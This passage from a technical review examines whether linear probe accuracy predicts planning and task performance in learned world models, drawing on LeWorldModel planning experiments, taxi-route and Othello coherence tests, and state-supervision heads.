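The small-cube model with the best split shows how much the fine-tuning data mattered. GRPO raised its solve rate from 35% to 67% on cubes eight moves from solved, and from 16% to 64% on cubes nine moves away. Its average over the whole test set rose from about 31% to 68%. The best of the 41 small-cube models with brief, fixed fine-tuning reached only 37.7% after GRPO, despite having four times as much pretraining data.

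A small share of the data is probably enough for pretraining, because probe accuracy leveled off quickly in the 41 runs. After that, more pretraining adds little to what a probe can read, while the model still has much to learn about choosing moves. The split that maximizes probe accuracy would therefore be a poor choice.

### Planning by distance

GRPO updates all of a model's weights, so the model can learn to use its activations in new ways. Some planners use activations in a fixed way instead. LeWorldModel, a latent world model that several recent studies build on, has an encoder that turns an image into a vector of 192 numbers, called a latent. A second network predicts the next latent from recent latents and actions. To reach a goal given as an image, the planner tries hundreds of action sequences inside the model and gives each one a cost:

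$$c_{\text{latent}} = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the predicted latent at the end of the sequence and $z_g$ is the latent of the goal image. The planner keeps the sequences with the lowest costs, samples new ones similar to them and repeats this many times.

#### A perfect probe and a bad distance

Suppose an object's position is $(x, y)$ and the encoder represents it as $(10x, y)$. The goal is at the origin. A linear probe recovers the position perfectly by multiplying the first number by 0.1 and leaving the second alone. But the planner goes wrong:

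| True position | True distance to goal | Latent | Latent distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The first position is five times closer to the goal, but the planner prefers the second.

A linear probe can undo any invertible matrix $A$ that the encoder applies to the state, but the planner can't. It compares $\lVert A(s - g)\rVert$ for each state $s$ with goal $g$, and this puts all states in the right order only if $A$ stretches every direction equally. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, derive a condition under which the planner is certain to rank two plans correctly. Suppose the encoder stretches true distances by a factor of at least $\mu$ and at most $L$, and the predicted final latent is off by at most $\epsilon$. Then a plan that ends at a true distance $c_1$ from the goal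 has a lower latent cost than one that ends at $c_2$ whenever

$$\mu c_2 > L c_1 + 2\epsilon.$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 1, $L$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0, so the right order is guaranteed only if the worse plan ends more than ten times as far from the goal as the better one.

#### Measuring the order of plans

Wang and colleagues measured how well the planner ranks action sequences. They took 30 start-goal pairs and drew 64 random action sequences for each. For each pair, they ranked the sequences once by latent cost and once by final distance from the goal in the simulator, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. Their measure, Plan-Real Spearman, is the average of these correlations over the pairs. It is 1 if the rankings always agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are always reversed.

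With $n$ plans and no ties, the correlation for one pair is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between plan $i$'s two ranks. If the planner ranks four plans correctly except for swapping the best two, then $\sum_i d_i^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 0.8$.

They used this measure on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The first model had LeWorldModel's standard training. The second also learned to predict the action from two successive latents. The third learned to do this too, and also to predict a demonstration's next action from the current latent and the goal latent. Neither added loss required the model to predict a state, and the planner didn't use the added output layers.

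| Training | State R-squared | Rank agreement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.90 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| With actions from successive latents | 0.89 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| With both action losses | 0.90 | 0.412 | 92.7% |

Success nearly doubled while the linear probes' scores for the state hardly changed. Their scores for actions also changed by at most 0.03. Probe scores would therefore have been of little use for choosing between these models.

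Rank agreement explains only part of the improvement. The first action loss raised rank agreement by 0.140, but the second lowered it slightly while adding almost 29 points to the success rate. Wang and colleagues also compared the rankings at the end of the planner's search, when all the remaining plans looked good, and found agreement close to zero for every model. The measure therefore mainly describes how well a planner separates good plans from bad ones early in the search.

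The size of the difference also depends on the setup. Each model came from a single training run of one epoch. With a smaller weight on the second action loss, the success rate was only 63.3%. In a comparison after ten epochs, the standard model reached 96% and the model with both losses reached 98.7%. Probe accuracy therefore did not reflect a large difference in how soon the models became useful for planning, though they ended up almost equally good.

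### Changing only how the planner reads the latents

Models trained in different ways may differ in more than probe accuracy. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping one trained model fixed and changing only the planner's cost function. In the task, TwoRoom, an agent moves between two rooms through a door. The model, a reproduction of LeWorldModel, reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away.

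A linear probe recovered the agent's position with an R-squared of 0.992, so the failures weren't due to missing information. They happened because latent distance rose with true distance only up to about 80 units, and fell slightly beyond about 120. For a distant goal, the planner could lower its objective function by moving the agent further from it.

| Cost the planner minimized | Goals reached, 100 steps away |
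|---|---|
| Distance between latents | 26% |
| Distance between positions read by the probe | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps between the two states | 98% |

In the second row, the planner used the probe's position estimates, without any retraining of the model. For the third row, Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps separated two recorded images. Its estimates tracked straight-line distance less closely than the probe's did, but they were about 24% higher for two points on opposite sides of the wall than for points equally far apart in the same room. A planner needs an estimate of how long it takes to reach the goal, and even a perfectly accurate position doesn't show where the walls are.

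These results come from one simple environment, with 50 goals per test and one training run per model. They still give clearer evidence than the PushT comparison that performance can be poor even when the state is readable, because all three rows used the same latents.

Planners also score predicted latents, whereas researchers usually fit probes to latents of real images. This mattered when Singh tested LeWorldModel's released weights, whose predictions were less accurate. A network trained only on latents of real images to estimate the number of steps made errors 74% larger on predicted latents. Even after the network was trained on both kinds, planning with it reached only 34% of distant goals, compared with 70% for the linear readout of position and 14% for the original cost function.

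*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the plan with the lowest predicted cost can be worse than the truly best plan by at most twice the largest error in predicted cost among the plans the planner considers. Average prediction error on recorded data doesn't limit that largest error, because a planner may consider actions unlike any in the data. A probe score on recorded images has the same limitation. In the paper's experiments, the rank correlation between prediction error and success was only 0.024.

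### Coherence over many moves

Researchers can also test what a model has learned about the state by looking at its outputs over several steps. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Teoh and colleagues later tested Next-Latent Prediction in the same setting. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The state consists of the current intersection (one of 4,580) and the destination.

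A single output can be right without any knowledge of the state. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. Every column is a legal move until it fills up, so a model that picks columns at random makes legal moves more than 99% of the time. Only a long sequence of moves would reveal that it doesn't track the board.

They therefore compared which continuations a model accepts, where accepting a continuation means giving each of its turns a probability above 1%. They used two tests:

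- **Compression** takes two routes that lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both, since the possible routes from there are identical. If any of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one route but not the other, the model fails for that pair.
- **Distinction** takes routes to two different states. Some continuations are possible from one state but not from the other, and the model should tell them apart. Recall is the share of these continuations for which it does.

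The last column below shows results for a test that sometimes forced the model off its route. Each turn the model chose had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random valid one.

| Training routes | Probe accuracy for intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
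| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

A linear probe on an untrained model identified the current intersection only 10% of the time, so training made the intersection much easier to read. But the two models trained on shortest routes nearly always failed the compression test, and a few detours made almost all their routes invalid.

The coherence tests are somewhat too strict for these two models. Training on shortest routes does little to teach a model to give a valid but roundabout turn a probability above 1%, much as training on optimal plans did little to teach the planners to rank valid but inefficient actions above impossible ones. The poor detour results are harder to explain this way, because a valid route always remained and the model only had to find one.

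The best model had the highest probe accuracy, but the difference in accuracy looked small. As accuracy rose from 0.91 to 0.99, the probe's errors fell to about one ninth, and the share of valid routes under detours rose from 8% to 100%. When probe accuracies are close to 1, error rates therefore show the difference more clearly. Even error rates didn't rank the other two models correctly, because the one with simulated traffic had a slightly better probe score but performed worse under detours.

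Li and colleagues' two Othello models differ in a similar way. The model trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When each move had a 10% chance of a detour, 97% of the random-game model's games were valid, compared with 5% of the championship model's. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had already made fewer errors on the random-game model.

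A compression test would also work for the cube. Many combinations of scramble and moves lead to the same state, and a model that tracks the state should give the same next moves after all of them. The test wouldn't need a probe, so it would avoid both the sceptic's objection to state heads and the problem with probe-based edits.

### When the state is missing

A low probe score can be more informative than a high one. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a task in which an agent steers one ball to a target while another bounces freely. The standard model represented the free ball but barely represented the one the agent controlled. A linear probe's predictions of the controlled ball's position had a correlation of only 0.16 with the true position. A nonlinear probe did no better, and the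 planner reached the target 1.1% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then added a physical-state head, trained to output each ball's position and size. They discarded it before planning. The table shows correlations for linear probes and planning success on this task and four others.

| Task | Probe, standard | Probe, with state head | Success, standard | Success, with state head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
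| Controlled ball, one free ball | 0.16 | 0.997 | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| Push-T | 0.971 | 0.985 | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| Two Room | 0.998 | 0.999 | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Robot arm moving a block | 0.667 | 0.670 | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | 0.872 | 0.872 | 84.8% | 89.6% |

With the head, the model succeeded where it had previously failed and where probes could barely read the position. Elsewhere the head raised success by 2 to 5 points, and the size of the gain had little to do with the change in probe score. Success on Reacher rose by 4.8 points with no visible change in probe score, while success on Two Room, where the probe was already almost perfect, rose by 2.0.

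Even on the ball task, better decodability may not be the only reason performance improved. The planner used only distances between latents, and the rank correlation of these distances with the true distances between positions of the controlled ball rose from −0.01 to 0.43. Distances between latents can reflect an object's position only if the latents encode that position, so the gains in decodability and distance correlation were probably linked.

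Predicting the state through a nonlinear head can make it easier to read linearly. On Push-T, training with a state head that had a hidden layer roughly halved the squared error of linear probes, from 0.057 to 0.030, while the error of nonlinear probes stayed at about 0.006. The cube's gains therefore might not depend on its linear head, but the effect could be different there because the model has to work out each new state from the moves instead of seeing it in an image.

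Another repair of LeWorldModel shows that a readable state isn't enough for good planning. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a pushing task with several small objects. The standard model succeeded in 0.3% of trials, and probes could recover neither the objects' positions nor the pusher's. Adding a loss that trains the model to predict the action from successive latents made the positions readable and raised success to 35%. The same loss with shuffled actions had no effect, so the gain depended on correct action labels. But on the harder pushing problems, the repaired model succeeded only 16% of the time, while a simple program with access to the true state solved them all.

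State supervision also tends to help less when a model already performs well. You et al. added a loss that required a linear layer to recover the true state from the predicted latent. This is the closest equivalent here to the cube's state head. Success rose by 7.8 points on the robot-arm task, where the standard model reached about 65%, but by only 1.2 points on Reacher, where the standard model was already near its maximum. Across four tasks, the correlation between the gain and the standard model's success was −0.91. Each task had only two to four seeds, and You et al. caution that the smaller gains may not be significant.

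The sceptic's objection to the cube's probe scores can also apply to the robot-arm task. In *PhyLatent* (2026), state supervision raised a linear probe's R-squared on that task from 0.744 to 0.874. *PhyLatent* presents these scores only as a measure of decodability because the model had trained on related physical quantities.

Probe accuracy is most useful for detecting when a model lacks information it needs. If a task depends on some part of the state, and a probe for that part with suitable labels and enough data scores close to what it would on an untrained model, there is good reason to expect poor performance. Probe accuracy can also predict how models will rank in performance when they differ mainly in how much they have learned about the state, as it did for solve rates on the large cube.

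Probe accuracy is a poor guide to performance when scores are already high or when two training methods change different things. It also can't show whether the fixed distance measure a planner uses suits the representation. This matters less for the cube, because fine-tuning and GRPO can adjust the later layers to use the colours in whatever coordinates the model has stored them. That adjustment requires training on moves, which is why using most of a fixed amount of data for move training worked best.
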